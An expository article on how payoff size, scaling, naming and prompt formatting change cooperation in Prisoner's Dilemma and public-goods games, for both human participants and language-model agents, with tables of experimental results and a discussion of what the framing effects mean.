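In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the size of the payoffs can matter only to people who, like Dora, weigh their own earnings against something else. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants to find out which payoffs matter most. Her analysis uses three indices:

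- Risk, (P − S)/P, is the share of P that a player loses by cooperating with a defector.
- Temptation, (T − R)/T, is the share of T that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator.
- Efficiency, (R − P)/R, is the share of R that both players lose if they move from mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Risk best explained why some one-shot games had more cooperation than others, while temptation best explained the differences between finitely repeated games. Payoffs that produce a lot of cooperation in one kind of game may therefore produce less in the other. The difference between women and men also depended on the payoffs. Women cooperated more than men when risk was low and less when it was high, with no difference on average, so a researcher who used only low-risk payoffs would have concluded that women are more cooperative.

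On an LSE blog, Mengel illustrates low risk with the television show Golden Balls, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If one steals, the other gets nothing whether they split or steal, so splitting carries no risk. The temptation to steal is large, yet contestants split surprisingly often.

Golden Balls is not strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, because P and S are equal. The payoff ordering also matters for Mengel's result. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed her 73 one-shot games and found that seven did not satisfy T > R > P > S. Across all 73 games, raising the risk index from 0.55 to 0.90 is associated with about 9 percentage points less cooperation. In the 36 games that satisfy both this ordering and 2R > T + S, the estimate is under 2 points and no longer significant.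 With so few games the estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes the original figure. The evidence that risk reduces cooperation is therefore fragile, but the reanalysis does not rule out an effect.

The games in Mengel's data also differed in their instructions and procedures. To isolate the effect of payoffs, Gächter and colleagues designed eight games, one for each combination of low and high values of the three indices. In one experiment, students in Nottingham and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played all eight games without learning any results between games. In another, 1,609 online workers played one game each. The table shows how much average cooperation changed, in percentage points, when each index went from low to high.

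| Index that rises | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Temptation, 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| Efficiency, 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

Efficiency was the only factor that affected cooperation in all three groups. Temptation reduced cooperation among people who saw several games and could compare them, but not among those who saw just one. So even the effect of a real change in incentives may depend on whether the same people face both versions.

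Efficiency rose in these games because P fell from 400 to 200 while R stayed at 500, which raised R − P, the denominator of both g and ℓ. In one pair of games, g falls from 1 to 0.33 and ℓ from 2.2 to 0.37. The finding therefore fits the rule that people cooperate more when g and ℓ are small, but it does not show that each matters separately.

### Payoffs that change only the units

Suppose a researcher multiplies every payoff by a positive number a and then adds a number b. T becomes aT + b, R becomes aR + b, and so on. Whenever one payoff is subtracted from another, b cancels out:

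- Against a cooperator, defecting now gains (aT + b) − (aR + b) = a(T − R).
- Against a defector, it gains (aP + b) − (aS + b) = a(P − S).
- Both gains are still positive, so defection is still the best reply to either choice.
- The new g is a(T − R)/a(R − P), and a cancels out, leaving the old g. In the same way, the new ℓ is a(P − S)/a(R − P), which is the old ℓ.

The thresholds for cooperation in repeated games depend only on g, ℓ and δ, so they do not change either. By contrast, Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating step by step, which changed g and ℓ and so created a new game each time.

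A game might set penalties of 0 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for being exploited. Players want low penalties, so the payoffs are 0, −2, −6 and −10.

| Version | T | R | P | S | g | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | 0 | −2 | −6 | −10 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Penalties times ten | 0 | −20 | −60 | −100 | 20/40 = 0.5 | 40/40 = 1 |
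| Original plus 10 points | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 |

All three are the same game. The prompt from the first section is also the same game, since its prison terms of 0, 1, 3 and 5 years are half the original penalties.

Mengel's indices stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, but change when a constant is added, as Gächter and colleagues point out. In the last row of the table, the risk index is (4 − 0)/4 = 1. If the researcher adds another 10 points to every payoff, it drops to 4/14, or 0.29. Two laboratories could therefore run the same game and report different levels of risk just because one included the show-up fee in the payoffs.

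The proof about the game predicts what players will do only if the stated payoffs include everything they care about and are measured in utility, a scale that reflects how much each outcome is worth to the player.

The first condition fails for Finn, who dislikes exploiting a cooperator as much as he dislikes 5 penalty points. Suppose he expects his partner to cooperate. With the original penalties, defecting would spare him only 2 points, so he cooperates. If the penalties are multiplied by ten, defecting would spare him 20 points, but his guilt would still be only as bad as 5, so he defects. Dora also cares about more than her own payoff, but her concern for her partner grows in proportion to the points, so she makes the same choice at every scale.

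The second condition can fail when payoffs are in money. A difference of $2 may seem important to someone choosing between $1 and $3, but trivial to someone choosing between $1,001 and $1,003.

### Dollars, cents and higher stakes

In *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation* (2009), Furlong and Opfer reported that people also react to the numbers themselves. When the reward for mutual cooperation (R) changed from $3 to 300¢, and the other payoffs changed to match, cooperation rose from under 10% to around 30%. They suggested that the brain represents numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. The logarithm of 3 is 68% of the logarithm of 5, whereas the logarithm of 300 is 92% of the logarithm of 500. In cents, R therefore seems closer to T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and defecting seems less attractive.

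Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, could not reproduce the effect. They note that the explanation is based only on R and T. The same reasoning applied to R and P would make mutual cooperation look better in dollars than in cents, which is the opposite effect.

Their first experiment used the standard payoffs with δ = 0.75. For 56 participants, the payoffs were small numbers, such as 3 and 5, and each point was worth 3.5 cents. For 58 others, the payoffs were a hundred times larger and each point was worth a hundredth as much, so everyone played for the same money. First-round cooperation was 65% with the small numbers and 58% with the large ones. The difference is not significant and is in the opposite direction to the original finding.

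For their second experiment, Kagel and Schley used Furlong and Opfer's software, in which people play 80 rounds against a computer that follows tit-for-tat. This table shows the results.

| Participants | Small numbers ("dollars") | Large numbers ("cents") |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for their points | 56% | 64% |
| Playing for pretend money | 33% | 42% |

Here the differences go in the original direction, but neither is significant. With only about 25 people in each cell, a real effect of 8 or 9 points could go undetected. Paying participants made a clearer difference than changing the size of the numbers. The paid participants came from the economics department's volunteer pool and the unpaid ones from the psychology department's, so the gap may partly reflect who took part. However, Furlong and Opfer had seen a similar gap among participants from the psychology pool, in unpublished results.

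Dal Bó and Fréchette rescaled every game in their pooled data on indefinitely repeated games to g and ℓ, which assumes that the original units do not matter. To test this assumption, they added to their statistical model the number they had divided each game's payoffs by and the number they had subtracted. Neither significantly predicted first-round cooperation in the first, seventh or fifteenth supergame. For people in laboratories, g and ℓ therefore seem to summarise the payoffs adequately, though the units could still have a small effect.

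Raising the real stakes is different, because ten times the money may not bring ten times the utility, and concerns like Finn's do not grow with the prize. Even so, higher stakes rarely have large effects. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) examines the American game show Friend or Foe, whose contestants face much the same choice as those in Golden Balls. Almost half cooperated, and behaviour was the same whether the stakes were $200 or more than $10,000. As in Golden Balls, cooperating with a defector pays no less than defecting, so the result may not apply to games in which S is below P.

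Stakes seem to matter more when each person faces several stake levels. In some experiments of this kind, people cooperated more when the stakes were low, as Finn would. Similarly, Gächter and colleagues found that temptation affected only the people who could compare games.

### The same game at ten scales

Language models respond to the scale of the payoffs far more than people do. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, The Anh Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties 0, 2, 6 and 10 by ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000, so the penalties listed in the prompt ranged from 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 at the smallest scale to 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 at the largest. By the proof above, g and ℓ are the same at every scale.

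Five models each played against a copy of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, announced ten rounds, listed all earlier moves and told the model to minimise its total penalty. Option A always meant defecting and Option B cooperating. Another line gave the model a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Each prompt was written in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. With ten payoff scales, five languages, four pairings of personas and ten repetitions, each model played 2,000 games, and the five models together made 200,000 decisions.

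The table shows each model's average cooperation at the scale where it cooperated least and the scale where it cooperated most.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 |

The highest of ten averages is always above the lowest, even if the scale has no effect. To compare the range with chance, the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For four of the models, no shuffle produced a range as large as the real one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, about one shuffle in 400 did.

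The models changed in different directions. Grok 4.20 mostly defected at the smallest scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative before levelling off, while Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative. Averaged over the five models, cooperation varied by only 15 points, less than it did for three of them individually. A researcher who looked only at the average would underestimate how much the scale matters.

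Most of the change occurred at or below the original scale. Going from ordinary to very large penalties had no consistent effect. A fixed reluctance to exploit others, like Finn's, cannot explain what Grok and GPT did, because it should produce the most cooperation when the penalties are smallest.

### When "selfish" models cooperate more

The scale also changed how models responded to their persona. The next table gives the cooperation rate of players told to be cooperative minus that of players told to be selfish, in percentage points.

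| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated less when told to be selfish, as expected. The instruction made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 Nano at those scales, and the other two models still cooperated more when told to be selfish. The study does not establish why. In a story about an interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police, but that would not explain why the effect depends on the size of the numbers.

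These reversals also show that Claude Haiku 4.5 was less stable than its 8-point range suggests. Its average cooperation rate stayed near 40% only because two changes cancelled out. Cooperation rose from roughly 30% at the smallest scales to about 50% at the larger ones among players told to be cooperative, and fell by about as much among players told to be selfish.

The scale affected the models' patterns of play as well as how often they cooperated. As the penalties grew, GPT-5.4 Nano's games looked less like constant defection and more like constant cooperation, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite moved away from constant cooperation towards play that looked more conditional. Most games matched no textbook strategy exactly, and ten rounds are too few to identify one with confidence. In all five models, a player's next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's.

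### Numbers, notation and a contradictory goal

The models may have responded to how the penalties were written rather than to their size. At the two smallest scales, every number in the prompt is 1 or less and most are decimals. A model may handle "0.06" differently from "6" because decimal payoffs are rarer in its training data or because it splits them into different pieces of text. To separate size from notation, a researcher could state the smallest game's penalties as 2, 6 and 10 hundredths of a point. If the models then played as they did with 2, 6 and 10 whole points, the notation would explain the difference between the two scales. The study also has no version that ranks the outcomes in words, which would show how the models play without numbers.

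Comparisons between languages are even less certain. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts are contradictory, because they list penalties and then tell the model to maximise its reward.

This contradiction matters because the proof holds only if the multiplier is positive. A model that took the Arabic or Chinese goal literally would try to get high numbers, which is equivalent to multiplying every payoff by −1. Option B would then be dominant, because it would earn 10 instead of 6 against a player who chose A, and 2 instead of 0 against a player who chose B. Both players would still do better if they both chose A (6 each instead of 2). The game would therefore still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the options reversed, so the researchers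 would count the model's defections as cooperation. They avoid this problem for their main result by comparing scales only within a language, where the wording stays the same. Even there, a model might interpret the contradictory goal differently depending on the size of the numbers.

The findings also may not extend to more capable models, which might treat games that differ only in scale as equivalent. Claude Haiku, GPT Nano and Gemini Flash-Lite are the small, cheap versions in their developers' ranges, and Grok ran without a separate reasoning stage. All 2,000 games cost less than $4 for GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 for Grok 4.20, the most expensive of the five models. Researchers who report a model's cooperation rate could therefore afford to repeat the test at several scales, including at least one with decimals.

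### What I give myself and what I give you

A researcher can also keep every final payoff the same but change how players arrive at it. In the 1960s the psychologist Dean Pruitt introduced decomposed games, which replace the matrix with a description of what each choice gives the player who makes it and the other player. A player's payoff is what she gives herself plus what her partner gives her.

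Here are three decompositions of the game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| Version | Cooperate: I give myself | Cooperate: I give you | Defect: I give myself | Defect: I give you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Harm | 3 | 0 | 4 | −3 |

Suppose Ann defects and Ben cooperates. In the gift version, Ann gives herself 1 and gets 3 from Ben, for a total of 4. Ben gives himself nothing and gets nothing from Ann. In the harm version, Ann gives herself 4 and gets nothing from Ben. Ben gives himself 3, but Ann takes 3 from him. Both versions leave Ann with 4 points and Ben with 0, as the matrix requires, and the other outcomes also match.

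In every version, defecting gains a player 1 point and leaves the partner with 3 fewer. But cooperating looks generous in the gift version, while in the harm version it looks like leaving the other person alone. Dora, who cares only about the final points, would treat the two versions alike, but someone who objects more to harming a partner than to withholding a gift would treat them differently.

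A Prisoner's Dilemma can be decomposed this way only if a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the partner does, which means that g and ℓ must be equal. The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can't be decomposed, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but 1 against a defector.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma described as a joint project

Buso, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Testing isomorphic invariance across social dilemma games*, list Pruitt's experiments among many in which features that should make no difference changed people's choices. Their own experiment compares two common ways of describing a social dilemma: the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public-goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much of a sum of money to contribute to a project that benefits everyone. Researchers often treat the two games as measures of the same willingness to cooperate,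 but usually give them different payoffs, numbers of players and choices. Buso and colleagues made all of these the same.

In the version for pairs, half of the participants read that they could choose option *o*, option *a* or one of two mixtures. The other half read that they had 240 tokens and could invest none, a third, two-thirds or all of them in a joint project. Each invested token returned 0.9 tokens to both players. Someone who invested everything therefore gave up 24 tokens overall and gave the other player 216, much as in a decomposed game. Both descriptions led to the same payoffs:

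- 240 each if neither cooperated
- 432 each if both cooperated fully
- 456 for a player who exploited a full cooperator, who got 216

g and ℓ are both 0.125, so cooperation was cheap. Everyone could see the full payoff matrix while choosing, and answered questions about it first.

The 384 students at Luiss University in Rome each played two rounds in groups of two or three. They did not learn the result of the first round before playing the second. The table gives average cooperation, where 100% means everyone chose the most cooperative option.

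| Choices | Described as options | Described as a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, first round | 59% | 42% |
| Groups of three, first round | 38% | 32% |
| All groups, both rounds | 50% | 35% |

People cooperated less when the game was described as a joint project, perhaps because they felt entitled to the tokens they started with, or because investing felt like a loss. The researchers had not predicted the direction of this effect. Talk of a joint project might also have encouraged people to think as a group and cooperate more. The two descriptions differ in several ways, so it is impossible to tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

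Attitudes to risk are an unlikely explanation. Players' points determined their chance of winning €14 instead of €4. With only two possible prizes, each extra point raises a player's expected utility by the same amount, however cautious the player is. Paying players this way is a practical way to meet the second condition of the proof.

Expectations probably explain part of the difference. Participants who read about a joint project also expected about 17 percentage points less cooperation from others, and people who expected less cooperation tended to cooperate less themselves. However, the researchers asked about expectations alongside the choice, so some participants may have stated beliefs that justified their choice.

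The effect of group size may also depend on the description. Moving from pairs to groups of three lowered first-round cooperation by 22 points when participants read about options and by 10 points when they read about a joint project. The difference between the two drops is not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether the size of the effect carries over from one description to the other.

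## Names, stories and available choices

Renaming a game can change how people play it, even when the payoffs stay the same. In 2004 the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported two experiments in which American students and Israeli pilots played several rounds of the same Prisoner's Dilemma. Some participants read that it was called the Community Game, and others that it was called the Wall Street Game. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which compares experiments of this kind, lists a difference of 34.6 percentage points in cooperation, based on 48 people who played seven rounds with a fixed partner.

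People who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, had also predicted how they would behave. Their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. This does not prove that people lack stable dispositions, because the instructors had seen the pilots at work rather than in games like this one, and a study with so few players could have missed a moderate link between predictions and behaviour.

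### Replications and null results

The table shows later comparisons alongside the original. Every experiment except the original had a single round. A positive difference means more cooperation, or larger contributions, under the first name.

| Year | Names compared | Game | Participants | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Community, Wall Street | Prisoner's Dilemma | 48 | +34.6 |
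| 2012 | Community, Stock Market | Prisoner's Dilemma | 448 | +18.5 |
| 2015 | Community, Banker | Prisoner's Dilemma | 52 | −8.9 |
| 2020 | Community, Stock Exchange | Prisoner's Dilemma | 204 | +10.7 |
| 2004 | Community, no special name | Public goods | 40 | +20.7 |
| 2009 | Community, Stock Exchange | Public goods | 93 | −0.5 |
| 2014 | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | Public goods | 528 | +8.7 |

The two largest Prisoner's Dilemma experiments found an effect in the same direction as the original experiment, but about half the size or less. The original estimate is imprecise because only a couple of dozen people played under each name. Repeated play may also have enlarged the original effect, because a partner who defects early gives the other player a reason to defect later.

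In the public-goods games, the 20.7-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but 40 participants are too few to tell whether there was an effect. The 8.7-point difference also narrowly missed significance, but it comes from 528 people, so any effect of those names is probably modest.

Three further studies compared a named game with an unnamed one and found no significant difference. This is weaker evidence against framing than it seems, because people also bring expectations to an unnamed game. Christoph Engel and David Rand found in 2014 that players treated a neutrally described Prisoner's Dilemma much like one described in cooperative terms, and cooperated less only when it was described as competitive. If an unnamed game already seems cooperative, calling it the Community Game may have little further effect.

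*Accounting for preferences and beliefs* also reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. They played a public-goods game in groups of four, and each person had 20 points to keep or contribute. In a single round, average contributions were between 10.5 and 11.9 points under all four names for the game: Community, Wall Street, Environment and a plain "Game". Participants then played ten more rounds, in new groups each time. Contributions again started at similar levels, but over the ten rounds they averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game.

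So the name may matter only once people have seen how others behave. But there were just two sessions per name, and everyone in a session kept meeting the same two dozen or so people. A few low contributions early on could have led the rest of the session to give less, whatever the game was called.

### Three ways a name could work

Emil, who is willing to cooperate with a cooperator, shows how the possible explanations differ. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator makes him feel as bad as losing 3 points would. With the standard payoffs, a single round is worth this much to him:

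| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Emil cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Emil defects | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

He gains 1 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 1 by cooperating with a defector, so he cooperates if he thinks his partner is more likely than not to do the same. The name "Wall Street Game" could stop him in three ways:

- It could change what he wants. If exploiting someone on "Wall Street" feels only as bad as losing 1 point, defecting against a cooperator is worth 4 and he defects whatever he expects.
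- It could change what he expects. If the chance he gives his partner of cooperating drops from 60% to 40%, he defects although he feels as bad about exploitation as before.
- It could change which game he thinks he is in. If he takes it for a contest to finish ahead of his partner, he should defect, because a cooperator can never finish ahead.

Under the second explanation, small causes can have large effects. Two players like Emil are in equilibrium if both cooperate and also if both defect. If they are nearly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, a slight change in expectations can move both from one equilibrium to the other.

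### Removing the need to guess

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested these explanations by varying which players had to predict their partner's choice. When both players chose at the same time, people cooperated more in the Community Game than in the Stock Market Game. The difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other saw that move before responding. It also disappeared when only one player controlled her own action, so she had no partner's decision to predict.

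The second mover provides the clearest test because, as in Reuben and Suetens's experiment, he doesn't have to guess what his partner will do. If his partner has cooperated, cooperating is worth 3 to Emil and defecting is worth 2, so he cooperates. A name that only changed his expectations would not affect that choice, but one that weakened his guilt or made him want to win would.

*Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) reports a similar contrast without using names. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player started with 100 units of experimental money. In one version, players could transfer any amount to their partner, who received double. In the other, they could transfer any amount from their partner to themselves, and whatever they left was doubled for the partner. Sending 30 in the first version has the same result as taking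 70 in the second.

The 106 participants were on average more than twice as cooperative in the first version, and they expected more cooperation from their partners. In a matching dictator game, where the other person had no decision to make, the wording did not significantly affect the generosity of 96 dictators. That sample may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, but the result agrees with earlier dictator experiments by Anna Dreber and others, in which social frames did not affect generosity either.

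Wording can change choices even when players have no one else's choice to predict. Goerg and colleagues cite an experiment by Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo in which a dictator alone decided whether 50 cents went to herself or to the recipient. People were more generous when the instructions described the choice in terms of stealing or taking rather than giving or donating. "Steal" implies that an action is wrong, whereas "Stock Market Game" describes a setting. This may be why "steal" can change what people want to do, while "Stock Market Game" mainly changes what they expect others to do.

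### What players say they expect

Researchers can also test the explanations by asking people about their expectations. In a 2011 study of one-round public-goods games, Martin Dufwenberg, Simon Gächter and Heike Hennig-Schmidt varied the game's name and whether they described the choice as giving or taking. They asked participants what they expected others to contribute (a first-order belief) and what they thought others expected of them (a second-order belief). The framing affected contributions and both kinds of belief.

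Players' second-order beliefs, their beliefs about what others expect of them, make it hard to separate what they expect from what they want. Someone who hates to disappoint people will contribute more if she thinks others are counting on her. If a game's name leads her to think others expect more of her, contributing becomes more attractive, even though her dislike of disappointing people has not changed.

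The study also shows that a name may not shift behaviour in the direction a researcher expects. Contributions in the "community" version were, if anything, slightly lower than in the version without that name. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found a significant reversal in a repeated game where one player moved before the others, with higher contributions in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game. The name no longer made a difference once the analysis accounted for players' first-order and second-order beliefs.

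This last result fits the explanation based on expectations, but it does not rule out a change in preferences. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2011), in *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, found that people's own choices as second movers influenced what they expected from others. Someone who returns cooperation tends to assume that others would too. If a name first made people more willing to cooperate, they would then expect more cooperation from others. Comparing only people with the same expectations would hide the name's effect, even though it began with a change in preferences.

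Dariel (2013), in *Cooperation preferences and framing effects*, objects that the studies behind the belief explanation never directly measured people's willingness to cooperate. A standard way to measure it is to ask how much someone would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Dariel asked 96 people in Zurich these questions, 21 in all, in one of three layouts. Most people's answers form a fairly orderly pattern, such as rising with the others' contributions. But answers jumped up and down for 30% of people when the questions appeared in a table in ascending order, 50% when the table was in random order, and 88% when the questions appeared one at a time in random order. Answers to the one-at-a-time version also predicted later contributions less well.

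So a measure meant to be independent of framing is sensitive to presentation. In the Zurich experiment with four names, answers to such questions differed slightly between the Community and Wall Street versions, and the Wall Street players, not the Community players, offered more. A separate test of how people divide money between themselves and others gave similar results under both names. Changed expectations remain the best-supported explanation for the effect of names like these, and the sequential experiment is the strongest evidence for it.

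### An option nobody has to choose

A researcher can also change the meaning of a choice by adding another option. John List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) let players in a dictator game take money from the recipient as well as give it. Dictators then gave less, although they could still give as much as before.

Suppose Hana has $10 and gives $2 when she may give anything from nothing to $5. She apparently prefers giving $2 to giving nothing. If she cares only about how much money each person ends up with, also being allowed to take $1 from the other person gives her no reason to switch to giving nothing. She might take the dollar, but then she would have to rank both giving $2 and taking $1 above giving nothing, which lies between them, and that would be an odd preference about money. A change from giving $2 is easier to understand if Hana also cares about how her choice looks, because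 giving nothing is the meanest thing she can do in the first game but a compromise when she can also take money.

A $2 gift is therefore poor evidence that Hana would pay $2 to help a stranger in another situation. She may have given part of it only to avoid the meanest option on the list. Bardsley raised the more sceptical possibility that giving is an artefact of the experiment rather than altruism. If the only thing a participant can do is give, she may conclude that the experimenter wants her to.

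One reply is that a motive can be genuine and still depend on the available options. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked people to judge how socially appropriate various choices were. Respondents considered the same outcome more appropriate when it came from giving in the standard game than when it came from taking in a version that allowed both giving and taking. Someone whose concern for appropriate behaviour carries over from one game to the other should therefore still give a different amount in each.

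Who owns the money at the start also matters. Oleg Korenok and others found that giving money is not equivalent to leaving it untouched, even when the final amounts are the same. A dictator who could take the recipient's money but leaves it alone has passed up a gain, either for the recipient's sake or to follow a norm that protects the recipient. A researcher who counted only positive gifts would record that restraint as zero generosity.

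Goerg and colleagues' dictator game results do not contradict these findings, because their two versions offered the same final amounts and differed only in the direction of the transfer, whereas List and Bardsley added new outcomes. Adding outcomes could also change behaviour in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If players could also pay to destroy a partner's earnings, defection would no longer be the most hostile choice, and more people might feel comfortable choosing it.

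### Stories for language models

In an early study of framing in language models, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari (2024) placed several games in five social contexts. As Robinson and Burden (2025) summarise it in *Framing the Game*, GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the context and showed little strategic reasoning. GPT-4 paid more attention to the structure of the game but tended to sort games into two crude categories. LLaMA-2 understood the games in a more nuanced way but was still sensitive to context. The prompts contained the payoff matrix, so the models could easily recognise that they were playing a game.

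Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, used frames that Engel and Rand had already tested on people. One player moved first, and the payoffs were T = 28, R = 20, P = 8 and S = 0. Depending on the frame, the instructions described the other participant neutrally, as someone who shared an enemy with the player, or as a competitor. Two copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds, with 200 pairs for each model and frame. The table shows cooperation rates.

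| Frame | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97% | 99.5% | 74% |
| Joint enemy | 86% | 76% | 77% |
| Competition | 77% | 41% | 57% |

GPT-4 was more cooperative than people in the neutral version and less cooperative than people in the competitive one, so their ranking depends on the frame. This comparison is rough, because people played a single round and the models' figures are averages over ten. But the two models played under the same conditions, and their ranking also changes with the frame.

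When the models played against people, the frames had less effect, and the joint-enemy version produced the most cooperation. The framing did not significantly change the people's choices. Engel and colleagues suggest that playing against a machine is itself a frame strong enough to override the others. Another possible explanation is that the models moved first, so the people could see each move before they answered. Ellingsen and colleagues had also found no effect of framing when players moved in sequence.

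Robinson and Burden wanted more variety than a handful of fixed contexts, so they had a language model, Llama 3.3, write a hundred short stories for each combination of a topic, a real or imaginary world, and a relationship between the two parties. Each story was meant to have the structure of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, but described the outcomes in words. Models read each story twice and chose option A or B each time, with the labels swapped on the second reading.

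The relationship between the players had the most consistent effect. GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of cases with allies, 61% with neutral acquaintances and 44% with enemies. For Llama 3.3 the figures were 54%, 49% and 40%. GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of cases on average in both real and imaginary worlds, but the choice of world had large effects within particular stories. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its cooperation fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 showed similar drops.

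Some of this variation may arise because readers infer different payoffs from different stories. In one example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms. If both choose strict terms, they achieve moderate success. If only one does, the other gains a short-term advantage in influence or reputation. A reader could reasonably prefer lasting success to a short-term advantage, which would put R above T. The story would then not be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating could be the best reply to a cooperator.

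However, Robinson and Burden report that choices varied just as much when a model explicitly described the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma. A model may still recognise the game without accepting its payoffs. To check this, a researcher could ask the model to rank the four outcomes for each party, then compare only the stories where its rankings give T > R > P > S.

### One persona in three formats

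Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, stated the game and its payoffs explicitly and varied how they described the player. Two copies of a model played ten rounds with the standard payoffs. The researchers gave them a persona with instructions to maximise their long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour, adjust their strategy and stay competitive. They wrote this persona as short prose, as a bulleted list and as a table.

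GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its choices with the prose version and 23.0% with the list. Each figure comes from 30 games. Allowing for the margin of error, the drop is between 62 and 88 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

The wording differed slightly between the prose and the list. The prose mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence, while the list gives it its own line. But the table contains almost the same phrases as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time when given the table, so the difference in wording alone does not explain its behaviour.

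Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs: tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. The next table shows the absolute change in cooperation, in percentage points, when a list or a table replaced the prose. The figures for the programs are averages over the four.

| Model | List, against a copy | List, against programs | Table, against a copy | Table, against programs |
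|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

For three of the four models, the list had a much larger effect when two copies played each other than when the model played the programs. Retaliation could explain this. If the list makes a model slightly more likely to defect early, its copy may defect in response, and the two may never return to cooperating. The moves of three of the four programs don't depend on what the model does, so an early defection against them can't provoke retaliation.

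The last two columns show that playing against a copy can also hide an effect. GPT-5.2 cooperated with its copy almost equally often whether its persona was in prose or in a table, but its play against the programs differed by 59 points on average. Two rules of play can look identical when copies meet and still differ against a constant defector, as Grim and unconditional cooperation do.

Some of the differences could come from how answers were recorded. If the software could not read a reply after one retry, it counted the move as defection, the practice that had misled Pechon-Elkins and Chun.

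Rewording the game had smaller effects than reformatting the persona. Describing the options as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points but hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. A third version called cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier". This is misleading, because a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing. Any change in play under that description could therefore be a response to the false information as well as to the tone.

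### When to average over a frame

Whether a framing effect is a nuisance or a finding depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Ye and colleagues call a change relevant if it corresponds to something meaningful in the situation under study, and irrelevant if it only reflects how the researchers built the simulation. Bullet points in a persona are irrelevant to a claim about whether strategic players cooperate, so a result that depends on them is partly an effect of formatting.

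For such features, a researcher can write several versions in advance, use all of them in every condition and average the results. The average is informative only alongside the spread. GPT-5.2's mean over the three formats is about 73%, but its rate was not close to that in any of them. Someone who planned to give the model its persona as a list would be badly misled by the mean and should use the 23% measured for that format.

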